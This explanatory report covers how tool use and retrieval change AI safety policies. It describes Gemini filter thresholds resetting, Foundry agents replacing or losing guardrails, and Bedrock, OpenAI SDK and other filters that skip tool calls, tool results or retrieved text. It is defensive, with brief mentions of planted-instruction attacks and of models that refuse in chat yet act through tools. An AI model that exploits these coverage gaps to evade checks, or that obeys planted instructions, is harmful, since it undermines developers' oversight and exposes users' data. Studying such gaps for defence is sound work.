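# How Enabling Tools and Retrieval Changes the Safety Policy Applied to AI Model Outputs

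## What a safety policy consists of, and what changes when tools are on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are released with rules about what they may produce. Some of these rules come from the model's training, and separate software enforces the rest. Developers can also connect a model to tools, which are outside functions that the model can request, such as web search or code execution. Connecting a tool can change the rules. In 2025 a developer reported on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Safety settings don't seem to work with search?*, that adding the Google Search tool to a Gemini request replaced the developer's filter settings with the defaults. In the posted example, a medium rating for harassment blocked the reply, although the developer had asked for blocks only at high.

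### The layers of a safety policy

A safety policy is everything that determines whether a model's output is produced and shown. Two products can run the same model under different safety policies. In September 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 carries extra safeguards against risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted customers. A virologist could have the same question answered by one product and blocked by the other.

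The innermost layer is the trained refusal, in which the model itself declines a request because it was trained to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations of the model without the surrounding safeguards, and warns that its results on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) measure only this one layer. This layer can vary between users. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for cybersecurity requests, and switches it on for accounts it considers higher risk.

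The model also receives a system prompt, which is text that the provider or developer places before the conversation. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI measured a similar effect by putting models into simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions. It counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer Astra, presumably because training had already taught Astra to avoid most of them.

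Filters are separate classifiers that can block text going into or out of the model, but they don't change how the model itself behaves. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks a response empties the content field and gives the model no feedback. Google's adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the developer sets a blocking threshold, which is the lowest level of estimated harm that the filter blocks. On Google's cloud platform, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so developers who want them must turn them on.

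Google's sample code shows how a threshold works. It instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the Python sample, the filter gives the reply a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium, and a threshold of "low and above" blocks it. A threshold of "only high" would have let it through. The Go sample sends the same request with the same thresholds, but the harassment score is 0.0003, presumably because the model wrote something milder that time. One blocked reply is therefore weak evidence that anybody has changed a rule.

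Developers can't adjust Google's filters for child sexual abuse material or sensitive personal information. These fixed filters return different codes from the adjustable ones. The code "SAFETY" means that content hit an adjustable threshold, and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" means that it hit a fixed filter.

Live monitors can steer a response as well as block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, so these two layers aren't independent. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the response altogether. The slowest layer is account enforcement, where the provider looks at patterns of violations and warns or bans the customer. Before launching its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a desktop, Anthropic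 also gave this layer an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

### What happens when a model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't search the web or send an email by itself. It writes a request and other software carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the process with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The developer sends the question together with a tool schema, a description of the tool with its name and parameters. Here the tool is "get_weather" and its parameter is a location.
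2. The model reads both and writes a tool call, a structured request naming "get_weather" with Paris as the location.
3. Ordinary code outside the model runs the lookup.
4. The tool response, a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius, goes back into the model's input along with everything before it.
5. The model writes its answer, or calls another tool.

Step 1 matters for safety because it changes the model's input as soon as a tool is available, even if the model never calls the tool and the user's question is identical. OpenAI inserts the schema into the system message, where a developer's instructions also go. Anthropic goes further and adds a special system prompt whenever a request includes tools. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the length of this prompt as 286 tokens (word fragments) for Claude Opus 5.5.

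Step 3 can happen in two places. Most tools run in the developer's own code, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes these as the vast majority of tool-use traffic. The developer receives the tool call, can inspect it, and decides whether to execute it. Hosted tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers. Claude may search, read the results and search again several times before the developer's application receives anything. The application usually gets a record of the searches afterwards, but by then it is too late for a filter in the developer's code to stop them, so only the provider can intervene earlier.

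The effect on safety also depends on what the tool does. Retrieval fetches documents or web pages and puts their text in the model's input. Providers call this search grounding when a search engine supplies the pages. Retrieval affects safety mainly through the added text, which neither the user nor the developer wrote. Other tools act on the world, for example by sending an email or changing a record. A filter on the final answer can hold back a bad summary of a web page, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. Code execution can be either kind of tool, depending on what the code does and what it can reach.

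### One request, with and without search

Anthropic's documentation includes the harmless question "What's the latest on the Mars rover?" Without search, the model reads the question and answers from its training, probably with a warning that its information may be out of date. With search on, it might write a query such as "Mars rover news", receive the text of several pages, and answer from those.

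Microsoft has a useful vocabulary for the places where a filter could read all this. Its Foundry platform, a service for building applications on AI models, lets developers attach a guardrail, a named set of filters and rules, to a model or to an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools). Foundry defines four intervention points, which are places in the pipeline where a filter reads text: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Applied to the rover question, they look like this:

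| Piece of text | Search off | Search on | Where a filter could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Yes | Yes | User input |
| The tool schema and the provider's added instructions | No | Yes | No point of its own |
| The search query the model writes | No | Yes | Tool call |
| The text of the pages that come back | No | Yes | Tool response |
| The final answer | Yes | Yes | Output |

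Chat has two intervention points, and tool use has at least four. Each further search adds another query and another batch of pages, and some monitors check text that isn't in the table. For example, the monitor OpenAI introduced with Astra inspects the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) as well as its actions.

An intervention point is only a place where a filter could go. Microsoft offers the two tool points for agents but not for plain models, and still labels both as preview features. A developer might filter the question and the answer but nothing in between. This hardly matters for the rover question, but it matters much more when the query contains a customer's private data or when one of the pages contains instructions planted for the model to follow.

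### Changed rules and changed effects

A policy shift is a difference between two configurations of the same model, either in the safety policy itself or in the policy's effect. People confuse the two because, from outside, both look like the same request getting a different result.

Sometimes the system around the model applies different rules when tools are on. In the Gemini search case, the thresholds in force were no longer the ones the developer had chosen. OpenAI made a deliberate change of this kind when it added its monitoring for misaligned behavior (roughly, a model acting against what its users or developers intend) to all tool-using traffic in its public deployment of Astra. It did not announce the same monitoring for plain chat.

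In other cases the rules and training stay the same but have a different effect. The model now reads a tool schema and perhaps several web pages along with the question, and it can respond with a structured call as well as prose. A habit of refusing in conversation may not carry over to tool use, and researchers have measured models that refuse a request in chat and then carry it out through a tool. Training may also work against refusal. Anthropic has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own tool schemas so that it calls those tools more reliably, which is good for customers but doesn't give the model practice at declining to call them.

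A developer's next step depends on whether a rule has changed or only its effect. If a rule has changed, someone can in principle find the change in a configuration file or the provider's documentation and reverse it. If only the effect has changed, the settings will look the same, so the developer has to run the same requests with and without the tool and compare the results. Fixing the problem may then take new training or an extra filter.

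It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. In another thread on Google's forum, *Safety settings reset to defaults under specific conditions*, a developer had switched off every adjustable filter and connected Gemini 2.5 Flash to a weather tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. The request was blocked with the code "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", which means the block came from a fixed filter that those settings don't control. The developer, who had first concluded that the settings had reset, eventually accepted that the harmful instruction in the test was to blame, but still found the model "somehow stricter" with the tool than without it. The thread doesn't show whether Google runs a stricter fixed filter when such a tool is present or the same filter reacts differently to an input that now includes a tool description.

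As that case suggests, tools can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, and a single change can do both. When the search tool restored Gemini's default of blocking at medium and above, the policy became stricter for anyone who had chosen to block only at high and looser for anyone who had chosen to block at low and above.

Some changes make the policy neither looser nor stricter, because the rules cover different subjects. Microsoft's guided setup for guardrails turns on code-safety controls and detection of protected material when developers say their agent generates, modifies or executes code. Similarly, OpenAI's instructions about getting the user's approval before a purchase have no chat equivalent, because a model that can only talk can't make purchases.

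## Filter settings that change when a tool or agent is configured

### The Gemini search report

The developer who found that Google Search reset Gemini's filter settings posted the code on Google's forum, with placeholders for the prompt and the system instruction. The code sent a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash with the hate speech and harassment filters set to "only high" and the other two adjustable filters, sexually explicit and dangerous content, set to "low and above". The ratings posted in *Safety settings don't seem to work with search?* were medium for harassment, which caused the block, and negligible for the other three categories.

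Only the harassment rating helps show which settings Gemini used. The other three ratings were negligible, and content rated negligible passes under every threshold.

The developer also described the opposite problem, without posting output for it. With the threshold at "low and above", Gemini still blocked only from medium upwards, so content with a low rating got through. One fault therefore blocked too much for one customer and too little for another:

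| Requested threshold | Harm rating | Expected result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only high | Medium | Shown | Blocked |
| Low and above | Low | Blocked | Shown |
| Low and above | Medium | Blocked | Blocked |

Medium content with a "low and above" threshold gives the expected result either way, so a developer who had tested only that combination would have missed the fault.

The fault also appeared with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which didn't support search, so declaring the search tool was enough to trigger it. It didn't appear in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. These details suggest that the filters worked but the thresholds didn't reach them, though only Google could confirm this.

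There is no public sign of a fix. A Google staff member replied that the engineering team would be told about the problem. The search thread had one reply and was last active on May 16, 2025, according to the forum's list of related topics under Tim_Zaplatov's *Safety settings 2025 Update?* (2025). Google's current Gemini API guide, *Safety settings*, mentions no exception for search, so if the reset still happens, it is a fault rather than a documented rule. The guide also uses a newer request format than the developer did, so the 2025 result may not hold for software written today.

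### What the same reset would do today

The developer's assumption that Gemini fell back on its defaults is uncertain. In April 2025, Firebase's *Understand and use safety settings*, a guide from Google's app-building platform, listed the default as blocking content with a medium or high probability of harm, which fits the report. But by then, the default for newer stable models in the Gemini API was no blocking. The search route may have fallen back on an older default that no longer applied to the model.

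For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the default threshold is now "Off". Nobody has reported that declaring a tool resets the thresholds to this default, so what follows is inference. If it did, the change could only loosen the policy. For example, if a children's homework app had set the filters to block everything rated low or higher, the reset would make the adjustable filters let through even content rated high for sexual material. If the developer had also turned on Google's jailbreak filter, which is off by default, the reset would presumably turn that off too. The model's trained refusals would remain, as would the built-in protections that developers can't adjust, such as those for child safety.

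The developer would also find it harder to notice that a filter was off. The problem in 2025 produced an empty reply with a rating attached. Google's cloud platform returns no ratings when a filter is off, so the homework app would receive an ordinary answer with no sign that the filter hadn't run. The developer would discover the problem only by testing with content that the filter should block.

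Alternatively, the old value may remain somewhere in Google's software, in which case the 2025 results would recur unchanged. Google's cloud documentation still labels "medium and above" as the default in its instructions for sending requests directly over the web.

### The weather-tool report

*Safety settings reset to defaults under specific conditions* reports that a developer who had connected a weather tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was blocked when asking Gemini 2.5 Flash about the weather in London. The block resembles the fault described above, but the same script worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which called the weather tool and answered.

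A reset to defaults couldn't have caused this block. The developer had already set the filters to block nothing, and the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash is "Off", which means the filters don't run. The error code also pointed to a fixed filter. The output contains no record of a tool call. The filter stopped the request before Gemini had asked for any weather data, which rules out the tool response as the cause.

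When a Google employee explained that the filter was fixed, the developer replied that the block always occurred with MCP tools and never without them. It didn't occur with Google's own tools, or with other Gemini 2.5 models using MCP. Even an empty tool with no function or description triggered the block. The developer added that the only thing in the test likely to raise a safety rating was profanity, which had never scored above medium. According to Google's documentation, the block's code usually indicates child sexual abuse material, so profanity would be an odd trigger.

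This seems to be good evidence that the tool triggered the filter. If the wording of a tool's description had been the cause, an empty tool should have made little difference, so the comparisons suggest that MCP requests go through a separate, stricter filter. But the developer later blamed the instruction after all, and maintained only that the model was stricter with MCP.

Those comparisons are hard to interpret because the developer didn't say how many times each one was run, and the posted script has a placeholder in place of the harmful instruction, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. They show at most that some borderline instruction passed without the tool and failed with it. A stricter filter, a different reading of the changed input, or chance could explain that.

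Google's services also apply filter thresholds differently. The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is harmful, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. The cloud platform uses both probability and severity by default. A developer who tried a request with a tool on one service and without it on the other could therefore get different results from the same threshold and wrongly blame the tool.

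### Thresholds that go missing without a tool

Google's forum also has complaints about ignored thresholds that don't involve tools. Gemini accepts requests written in OpenAI's format, with the filter settings in an extra field. A user, aliencaoao, found that settings sent this way had no effect, and staff notified the engineers (*Safety_settings not working when using OpenAI compatibility extra body*). A later poster complained that Google had promised a fix in May and again in July but hadn't delivered one (*Safety_settings still doen't work in OpenAI API Compatibility Layer?*). A developer of a storytelling app blamed code generated by AI Studio, which had started putting the settings in a different part of the request (*AI Studio and safety settings*).

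These reports make it more likely that the search fault has a mundane cause, such as a route failing to pass the thresholds to the model. The thresholds are sent with each request, and a route that Google built for search, or for OpenAI's format, can drop them. It makes sense to send the same request by the same route without the tool before blaming the tool for a suspected reset.

### How Microsoft replaces a model's guardrail

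Google's search reset looks like an accident, but Microsoft's Foundry platform has a documented rule under which adding an agent to a model can also replace the filter settings.

In September 2025, a Microsoft moderator answered Skytt's question, *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?*, by saying that filters couldn't be attached to an agent. Filters belonged to the model deployment (a customer's own running copy of a model), and every agent built on that deployment used them. Microsoft has since introduced guardrails for agents, which are still in preview, so the same model can now have one set of filters when an application calls it directly and another when an agent uses it.

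If an agent has its own guardrail, Microsoft ignores the model's guardrail instead of merging the two or using the stricter setting. For example, if the model's guardrail detects personal information and the agent's doesn't, nothing checks the agent's traffic for personal information, even though the model's settings still list the control.

An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, an agent uses a GPT-4o mini deployment with a guardrail called "MyCustomGuardrails", so the agent gets that guardrail too. Microsoft's default guardrail applies only if the model already uses it or someone assigns it to the agent. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, however, deselecting an agent from a guardrail assigns the Microsoft default to it. This could surprise a developer who expects the agent to inherit the model's custom guardrail again.

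Even an inherited guardrail doesn't do the same work on an agent as on a model, because Foundry skips whatever the agent or model doesn't support:

| Control or option | Runs on models | Runs on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence | Yes | Yes |
| Detection of prompt attacks and personal information | Yes | Yes |
| Spotlighting | Yes | No |
| Groundedness | Yes | No |
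| Checks on tool calls and tool responses | No | Yes |
| Flagging content without blocking it | Yes | No |

The two controls that agents lose are meant for retrieved text. Spotlighting marks outside documents so that the model is less likely to obey instructions hidden in them, and groundedness detection checks whether an answer is supported by its sources. A company that moves a document-answering service from a plain model to an agent would probably want both, but it loses them even if it keeps the same guardrail. Microsoft lists this among the reasons an agent's behavior may not match its guardrail. 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026), a developer writing on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, warns in *Day 22｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* that having a guardrail ID is not enough for an agent, and recommends checking which controls are actually deployed.

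### Microsoft's violence example

In Microsoft's example of the replacement rule, the model's guardrail sets violence detection to High for user input and output. The agent's guardrail sets it to Low for both and has no violence control for tools.

| Intervention point | Model called directly | Model used through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low |
| Tool call | Doesn't exist | No violence check |
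| Tool response | Doesn't exist | No violence check |
| Output | High | Low |

Suppose a user asks this agent to look up a news story about a stabbing. Foundry checks the question for violence at the Low setting. No violence filter checks the search query the agent then writes or the article it receives. Foundry checks the final answer, also at Low. A gruesome passage in the article can therefore reach the model, and the filter can catch it only if the model repeats it in the answer.

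The gap affects tool calls and tool responses partly because Microsoft limits which controls customers can remove. Most customers can change the violence control on user input and output but can't delete it. Microsoft's default policy sets violence to Medium for prompts and completions but lists no settings for tool calls or tool responses, so an agent that inherits the default may have the same gap as the example.

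Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the agent is stricter or looser than the model on the question and the answer. Its table of settings describes Low as flagging content "at low severity and above" but also labels it the least restrictive setting. High flags only the most severe content, yet the table labels it the most restrictive. If the descriptions are right, both labels must be backwards, since a filter that flags more content is stricter. Microsoft's separate guide to severity levels has the same contradiction.

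Other pages support the descriptions over the labels. In an account of its content filters, Microsoft calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the strictest configuration. According to a comment in Microsoft's sample code, the filters block medium and high severity but allow low severity. A Medium threshold should work this way if the setting names the lowest level that the filter blocks. On this reading, the agent's Low setting is stricter than the model's High.

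But some of Microsoft's advice implies the opposite. Microsoft tells developers to start with higher thresholds and lower them once they are comfortable, and it gives "High blocking" as an example of a setting that is too restrictive. The portal's labels are a likely explanation. According to a third-party guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, "High blocking" in the portal blocks low, medium and high severity content, while "Lowest blocking" blocks only high severity. If the violence example follows those labels, the agent's setting is looser than the model's.

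Microsoft's example of low-severity violence is a claim that physical punishment corrects bad behavior without harming children. If the setting labels refer to the lowest severity that the filter blocks, the model would accept this claim and the agent would block it. If they refer to the amount of blocking, the model would block it and the agent would accept it. Testing with high-severity content wouldn't show which reading is right, because both settings block it either way. The descriptions of what each setting does seem more trustworthy than the labels, but a developer who depends on the answer should send a low-severity sentence to both the model and the agent.

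### Agents that start without a guardrail

Foundry's inheritance rule has an exception for "hosted agents", which developers write themselves and upload as packaged software. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, a developer attaches a guardrail through an optional setting called "rai_config". Without this setting, the agent runs with no content safety guardrail. If the developer includes it but doesn't name a policy, Foundry applies the Microsoft default.

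If developers don't set a guardrail for an agent, an ordinary agent inherits its model's guardrail, but a hosted agent gets none. The model that a hosted agent calls may still have filters on its own deployment, but those would cover the traffic to and from that model and not necessarily everything the agent receives or returns. Developers can check whether a hosted agent has a guardrail by retrieving the agent's stored settings from Foundry or by sending a prompt that the policy should block. If the guardrail is working, Foundry rejects the prompt before the agent runs.

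Large organizations can also set a minimum, because Microsoft lets administrators require certain guardrail controls on all model deployments in a subscription or resource group. Under the replacement rule, however, a deployment could meet that minimum while an agent built on it used a weaker guardrail. Microsoft seems to have recognized the wider problem. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), published in November, describes a dashboard that shows administrators whether an individual agent, and not only its model, complies with the organization's policies. Brady (2026) reported in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that guardrails with custom rules were in private preview in late November, so the list of controls that work on agents may soon change again.

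## Tool calls and tool responses that filters do not read

Some filters read neither tool calls nor tool responses, so a filter can check less once tools are on, even if the developer's settings haven't changed. A developer who looks only at the settings won't notice the gap.

### What an Amazon Bedrock guardrail reads

Amazon Bedrock is a service for running AI models on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. A Bedrock guardrail can filter harmful content, banned topics and personal information. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail checks the input first and returns a preset message if it finds a violation. Otherwise, it checks the model's response, which it can block or mask.

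But none of the guardrail's filters evaluate the tool schemas that the developer sends, the arguments that the model writes in a tool call, or the tool results that the application sends back, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, which covers Bedrock's interface for conversations.

Suppose an insurance company sets its guardrail to block Social Security numbers, and a customer asks the company's assistant to email a summary of a claim. The assistant looks up the claim, and the record contains the customer's number. It then uses an email tool to send a message that includes the number. The guardrail reads only the customer's request and the assistant's final answer, "I've sent the summary", and not the record or the email, so it blocks nothing.

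Whether the guardrail checks a piece of text depends on which field of the request contains it. The guardrail checks a record pasted into an ordinary message but not the same record returned by a tool. A developer who turns a document lookup into a tool can therefore lose that check without changing the guardrail.

Developers can also easily miss that the guardrail evaluates system prompts only if they are marked for checking. AWS lists system prompts among the text that the guardrail evaluates, but explains this condition further down the same page. If a developer marks part of a user's message, the guardrail skips most of what the developer left unmarked.

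Developers can see some of this in Bedrock's trace, an optional record of what the guardrail did. In one example, the application sends an instruction to answer only with a list of songs, followed by a marked request for a heavy metal playlist. The trace shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, which is the length of the request without the instruction. AWS doesn't explain whether tool results count toward the total, so the guardrail may not have read them even when the trace shows full coverage.

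### Passages from a knowledge base

Bedrock also has its own retrieval feature, called a knowledge base, which searches a company's documents and gives the relevant passages to the model. Guardrails don't evaluate these passages. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* warns that guardrails apply only to the input and the generated response.

The user may still see the passages. Bedrock returns them with the answer as citations, and in the AWS console a user can select a footnote to read an excerpt from the source. A guardrail that blocks graphic descriptions of injuries could remove one from an answer about workplace accidents but allow another, mildly worded answer with a footnote that contains the same description.

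Developers can also fetch passages without having a model write a response. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and retrieve data* says they can include a guardrail with this kind of request and repeats the warning about retrieved references. Since there is no generated response, the guardrail presumably checks only the search query.

This gap matters less for a folder of product manuals than for a web search, because the company chose the manuals. It matters more if the knowledge base includes customer emails or support tickets, which people outside the company wrote.

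### AWS's three extra checkpoints

In August 2026, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* named four ways in which guardrails on the model alone leave an agent exposed:

- The agent passes parameters to a tool without any check on them.
- Data from outside sources enters the agent unchecked.
- Misleading content can skew the agent's advice, for example on loans or health care.
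- In a system with several agents, one agent can pass bad content to the next.

The post adds three checkpoints using Strands, AWS's toolkit for building agents. Each one sends text to a Bedrock guardrail at a particular moment. The sample code shows exactly what they read:

| Checkpoint | When it runs | What the sample code reads | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound data | Before the agent calls the model or a tool | Text in the latest user message | A short notice replaces the conversation |
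| Tool interaction | Before each tool runs | Each parameter that is plain text | The agent cancels the call |
| Outbound data | After each tool runs | Text in the tool's result | An error message replaces the result |

In the insurance example, the tool interaction checkpoint would scan the email before the agent sent it, and the outbound checkpoint would scan the claim record before the model read it. These checkpoints help least with misleading content, because a web page can be wrong without containing anything a harm filter is designed to detect.

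The sample covers less than the post's description suggests. AWS describes the inbound checkpoint as covering user input and data from other agents, tool servers and retrieval, but the code checks only the latest user message. The tool interaction checkpoint skips parameters that hold a list or a nested structure. Despite its name, the outbound checkpoint doesn't check the agent's final answer. The model's own guardrail is meant to do that, but the sample agent doesn't have one. AWS presents the checkpoints as an addition to model-level protection, but a developer who copied only the sample would check the tools and not the answer.

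The outbound checkpoint also applies the guardrail's output policies to a tool result, even though the result is about to become model input. So a filter that the developer has turned on only for input won't run on a web page returned by a search tool.

The checkpoints can also make the safety policy stricter. AWS's example gives the web search tool and the customer database separate guardrails so that each tool gets suitable rules. The code keeps these guardrails separate only for tool calls and tool results, while both check every user message. Adding the database tool can therefore get a request blocked even when the user only wants a web search.

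AWS offers other ways to add checks. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that scores text between 0 and 1 at any step of an agent's work, and the application decides what to do with the score. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a July 2026 walkthrough, shows how to run the same kind of check at a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. The agent's code doesn't need to change, so a developer who builds a new agent behind the gateway can't forget to add the check.

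### Guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library that developers use to build agents in their own software. Its guardrails are functions that developers write, separate from the safeguards OpenAI runs, such as its monitors for misaligned behavior. If a guardrail doesn't run, OpenAI's filters may still check the text.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that an input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow, and an output guardrail only if its agent is the last. If a shop uses one agent to sort customers' requests, a second to handle refunds, and a third to write the reply, any input or output guardrail on the refund agent would never run, even though that agent moves the money.

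Developers can fill this gap with tool guardrails, which are attached to a tool and run each time an agent calls it. They can check the arguments before the tool runs and the result afterwards. In OpenAI's example, a guardrail rejects any call containing "sk-", a common prefix for secret keys, and returns an instruction to the model to remove the secret before trying again.

Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer defines, but not hosted tools or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files with patches. The exclusion of hosted tools is understandable, because they don't run in the developer's code. The built-in tools are excluded only because they take a different route through the SDK. They are also some of the most powerful tools an agent can have, so a developer who has put guardrails on every custom function may still have none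 on the riskiest actions.

OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a Japanese edition of the guide from May 2026, adds that tool guardrails don't run when one agent hands a conversation to another, and that developers can't attach them directly to an agent used as a tool. There may now be fewer exceptions. In August, the security vendor Arcjet reported that developers could also put guardrails on tools from local MCP servers, but still not on hosted ones.

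Human approval covers more than filters do. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends it for actions such as cancellations and shell commands. The model can still propose an action, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it, even if the request comes from an agent deep inside the workflow. Requiring approval is reasonable for a refund but would be tedious for every web search.

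### Why a guardrail can trigger too late

By default, the SDK runs an input guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time. This can go wrong when the agent has a tool that changes something. Suppose a shop's guardrail is meant to stop people from canceling other customers' orders:

1. A user asks the agent to cancel order 123, which belongs to somebody else.
2. The SDK sends the request to the guardrail and the model at the same time.
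3. The model responds first with a call to the cancellation tool, and the SDK runs it.
4. The guardrail finishes, flags the request and stops the agent.

The guardrail checked the right text and classified it correctly, but it finished too late to prevent the cancellation, so the order stays canceled. This could easily happen if the guardrail itself calls a language model, as in OpenAI's examples, because that call may take as long as the agent's first step.

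In plain chat, the same delay is mostly harmless because the application can still withhold the answer, and the developer only pays for some text that nobody sees. The default is therefore sensible for a chatbot but becomes risky when someone adds a tool. Developers can make the model wait for the guardrail by setting `runInParallel` to false, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky.

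A guardrail that runs on time can still have a bug. OpenAI's sample guardrail is supposed to stop a customer support agent from doing math homework, but in a copy from March 2026 the condition is reversed, so it would let homework through and block everything else. The condition is correct in OpenAI's November guide.

### Filters with different gaps

Bedrock skips both tool calls and tool results, but other products skip only one of them. Agentgateway is proxy software that passes messages between an application and the models or tools it uses. According to its *About guardrails*, its request filters read the system prompt, the messages and the tool results, and its response filters read the model's text. By default, neither reads the arguments of a tool call.

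Developers can make the filter check tool call arguments by listing "ToolInput" in a setting called "scope", but this list replaces the default one. A developer who lists only "ToolInput" turns off the checks on everything else.

A filter on responses can read a tool call's arguments and stop the call before it reaches the application. A filter on requests receives the arguments only when the application sends the conversation back to the model, and by then the tool has usually run. Agentgateway doesn't run response filters by default on streamed answers, which the user sees as the model writes them. Developers can turn the filters on, but the filters can then read only message text, not the arguments of tool calls.

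Agentgateway can use a Bedrock guardrail as one of its filters, and the guardrail then covers more than it does in Bedrock. It reads tool results by default on this route, according to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*. An older version of that page listed only the system prompt and message text as the default. A company could therefore have switched from one default to the other by upgrading the proxy, without editing any rules.

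Mistral, a French AI company, has a simpler design. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* documentation describes custom guardrails that check only the input, before the request reaches the model, so they can't stop a harmful answer or tool call that the model writes in response to an innocent question. Developers who want to check other text have to send it to Mistral's separate moderation service and act on the scores themselves. The documentation doesn't make clear whether a tool result counts as input when the application sends it back to the model.

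Some products offer a filter at every stage, as Microsoft does with the four intervention points for Foundry agents. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes filters for retrieved passages and for the arguments and results of tool calls, but notes that developers most commonly use the input and output filters.

Filters that read every piece of text can still miss a problem if they judge each piece separately. *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* (Posta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a configuration file, looks up credentials in a database and then contacts an outside website. The rules may permit each step, and only the sequence looks suspicious. The Microsoft toolkit keeps a record of earlier calls for this reason. It also defines eight intervention points, including one just before the model runs, where a filter can inspect the tool schemas that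 Bedrock's guardrails skip.

### Coverage by platform

The table shows what each platform's filters read, with the date of the documentation. "Tool call" means a check before the tool runs, and "available" means the developer must set up the filter. One of the unknown cells is for Bedrock's knowledge bases, which can split a question into several searches. AWS doesn't specify whether the guardrail checks those searches.

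| Platform | Date | User input | Tool call | Tool response or retrieved text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock guardrail, Converse | November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bedrock guardrail, knowledge base | November 2026 | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes |
| AWS's sample checkpoints | August 2026 | Latest message | Plain-text parameters | Text only | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, developer's functions | November 2026 | First agent only | Available | Available | Last agent only |
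| OpenAI Agents SDK, hosted and built-in tools | May 2026 | First agent only | No | No | Last agent only |
| agentgateway, model filters | December 2026 | Yes | Not by default | Yes | Yes, but not by default if streamed |
| Mistral custom guardrails | Undated | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, agents | Undated | Available | Available in preview | Available in preview | Available |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Undated | Available | Available | Available | Available |

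## Rules and monitors written for tool-using products

Providers sometimes write new rules for a product because it has tools, and these are often stricter than the rules for chat. The clearest documented case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. It could use websites through a browser, run code in a terminal (a program for typing commands to a computer), and read a user's email and files through connected apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the rules, product limits and monitors that came with it.

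ChatGPT agent was also a new model, in the same family as OpenAI's o3, so differences between it and earlier products can come from its training as well as its tools.

### What ChatGPT agent was forbidden to do

OpenAI's usual rules, such as those against hateful content and criminal advice, still applied to the agent. OpenAI also wrote or refined rules for it against three kinds of task. The agent should not search online for personal information that people strongly expect to stay private, or infer such information from what it finds. It should not gamble or trade in regulated goods. It should also not help with certain high-stakes financial activities, such as account transfers.

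These rules restrict what the agent does, not what it discusses. A chatbot can explain how to move savings to another bank without breaking them, but an agent asked to log in and make the transfer is supposed to refuse.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse these tasks, and it also put limits on the product:

- The agent asks for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email.
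- On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.
- OpenAI blocks the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.
- At launch, the terminal could use the network only to download images, certain datasets and related information.
- ChatGPT's memory was off at launch, so that a malicious web page couldn't trick the agent into leaking it.

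Several of these ideas came from Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI had built on GPT-4o and released that January. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) distinguishes tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps toward them. Buying shoes was an acceptable task, but completing the purchase was an action that needed the user's approval. Trading stocks was a task that Operator was supposed to refuse outright.

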